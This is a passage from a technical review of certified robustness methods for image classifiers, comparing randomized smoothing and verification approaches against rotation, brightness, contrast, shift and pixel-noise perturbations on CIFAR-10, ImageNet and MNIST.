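For most compositions, no formula for $p$ and $g$ is available, so the researchers estimate both by drawing samples, sorting them to find the worst possible classifier, and interpolating between points on a grid. These estimates have small errors, which makes the certificates less strict than the exact theorem. The estimation needs to run only once per transformation because the same two functions apply to every picture.

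The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. Korzh and colleagues also report the figures for the competing method. A contrast of 1 leaves the image unchanged. Gamma correction raises each colour value to a power.

| Changes | Ranges | Korzh and colleagues | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69 | 68 |
| Shift | ±56 pixels each way | 49 | 28 |
| Contrast, brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, ±0.4 | 62 | 59 |
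| Gamma, contrast | 0.8 to 1.4, 0.6 to 2.0 | 62 | – |
| Brightness, shift | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46 | 2 |
| Contrast, shift | 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 9 | – |
| Contrast, brightness, shift | 0.8 to 1.2, ±0.2, ±15 pixels | 6 | – |
| Shift, blur, brightness, contrast | ±3 pixels, 1 to 3, ±0.1, 0.95 to 1.05 | 20 | – |

Accuracy is very low when shifts are combined with large contrast changes. Korzh and colleagues explain that these random changes are so strong that the true class often gets less than half of the votes, even on an unaltered image.

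The comparison probably favors the newer method. *TSS* itself reports 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction, a range that includes every shift in the second row. It also reports 32.8% for blur, shift, contrast and brightness together, over ranges that appear wider than those in the last row. The networks and their training differed, so these figures don't show which bound is tighter. The main advantage of General Lipschitz is that it covers new compositions, such as gamma with contrast, without a separate proof for each.

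General Lipschitz doesn't cover rotation, and its experiments don't add noise to the transformed image. It therefore gives no guarantee against the composite attacks in the 2022 study.

### Covering every angle of a rotation

For rotation, *TSS* smooths over pixel noise instead of angles. It proves safety for a chain of small balls that together cover every rotated copy:

1. Rotate the picture by $N$ evenly spaced angles.
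2. Smooth the classifier with normally distributed noise on every colour value, and calculate a safe $\ell_2$ distance around each rotated copy. Call the smallest of these distances $R$.
3. Find an upper bound $M$ on the $\ell_2$ distance from any rotated copy, at any angle in the range, to the nearest of the $N$ copies.
4. If all $N$ copies get the right label and $M<R$, the label is right at every angle.

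The third step needs a Lipschitz constant for the rotation, not the network. Between each pair of neighbouring angles, the method measures the image distance at many finer angles and adds an allowance for how much it could grow between them. The allowance depends on how far each pixel is from the centre, since outer pixels move faster, and on how much the colours vary along the pixel's path. One CIFAR-10 calculation used 556 angles with 200 finer angles per gap and took under two seconds per image. The classifier has to run only on noisy versions of the 556 rotated copies, since the finer angles are used only to measure image distances.

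Before classification, all pixels outside the largest centred circle are set to black. This avoids sudden jumps when the corners of a rotated picture enter or leave the frame, but it also removes about a fifth of the picture.

The guarantee applies to an original picture that the tester knows. A system in use receives only the submitted picture, which somebody may already have rotated. Fischer and colleagues distinguish these cases and also offer the stronger, individual guarantee. Their method computes limits on every original that could have produced the submitted picture, then bounds the interpolation error over all of them. This takes more computation at test time and gives looser bounds.

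### How much pixel noise the guarantees allow

Smoothing over pixel noise has a useful side effect. If an attacker rotates the picture and then adds noise of $\ell_2$ length at most $r$, the result is within $M+r$ of one of the $N$ copies. The label is therefore safe if $M+r<R$. Unlike a stability measurement on clean pictures, this condition limits the effect of noise at the rotated picture, where composite attacks do their damage. With an added brightness change of up to $b_0$, the condition becomes

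$$R>\sqrt{(M+r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}\,b_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the random brightness changes used in smoothing.

*TSS* tested this on 500 pictures from each data set. The table gives certified accuracy and, for comparison, accuracy under the strongest attack tried, in per cent:

| Attacker may use | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet certified | ImageNet attacked |
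|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 63.6 | 69.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| and brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 68.2 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| and noise, $\ell_2\le0.05$ | 55.2 | 64.0 | 26.6 | 36.4 |

True robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all three changes together is therefore between 55.2% and 64.0%, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling. The attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.4%.

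However, the noise here is tiny by the standards of attack studies. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 image file, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 allows an attacker to change 162 of the 3,072 colour values by one step each. The usual pixel budget of 0.031 allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 1.72, which is 34 times as far. To be sure of staying within the $\ell_2$ budget, a pixel attacker would have to keep every change below

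$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx0.0009$$

which is less than a quarter of one step. The guarantee also doesn't include the sideways shifts of an RT attack.

Stronger smoothing wouldn't easily close this gap. ImageNet pictures in these tests have 150,528 colour values, so the pixel budget of 4/255 that Hsiung and colleagues used corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 draws per angle, $R$ is at most about 1.6, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.9 for $R$ to reach 6.1. But raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 already lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 46.2% to 32.2%, and certified accuracy under rotation from 30.4% to 20.0%.

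### Guarantees without random sampling

Another approach bounds the network's outputs directly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) encloses each pixel's value between piecewise linear lower and upper bounds that depend on the rotation angle. It fits the bounds to sampled angles, then uses a Lipschitz constant to shift them so that they hold at every angle. A verification program then checks whether any image within the bounds could get a different label.

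This proof has no sampling error, but it works only for small networks and, on colour images, only for small changes. On MNIST, Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, in ten separate ranges of angles. On CIFAR-10, they certified 66.0% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees with 2% shear, up from 54.2% for an earlier method. They didn't include pixel noise, but in principle they could do so by lowering each lower bound by $\epsilon$ and raising each upper bound by $\epsilon$. The wider bounds would cover a composite attack with the usual kind of budget, but fewer images would be certified.

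Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, certify robustness at the usual pixel budget, but separately from rotation. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained jointly for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ robustness, classifies 49.5% of unmodified images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 34.2% for pixel noise of up to 8/255, and also 34.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. An image with both certificates is safe from a union attacker limited to those changes, but neither certificate covers noise added to a rotated image.

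### Certificates from 2026

Recent work has moved towards changes that no simple formula describes. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, find the 500 training pictures most similar to the input and add random noise only in the directions in which these pictures vary. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the pictures vary more. In a smile-detection test on 100 photographs of faces, certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

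The two figures describe regions of different shapes and sizes, so they don't show that one classifier is twice as robust as the other. A picture counts as certified once the true class reliably gets more than half of the votes, even if the safe region is very small. The ellipsoid has no thickness outside the directions found from the neighbours, so a pixel attacker can easily leave it. Niazi and colleagues keep the noise directions fixed while the picture changes, whereas a deployed system would have to find the neighbours of the altered picture.

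*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a written description of a change, such as different weather, and calculates how far that change can go in the model's internal representation of pictures and text before the prediction changes. The calculation uses an exact formula and doesn't need a generative model of the change. But a real change in the weather may not move the representation in the direction the words suggest, in which case the guarantee wouldn't cover it.
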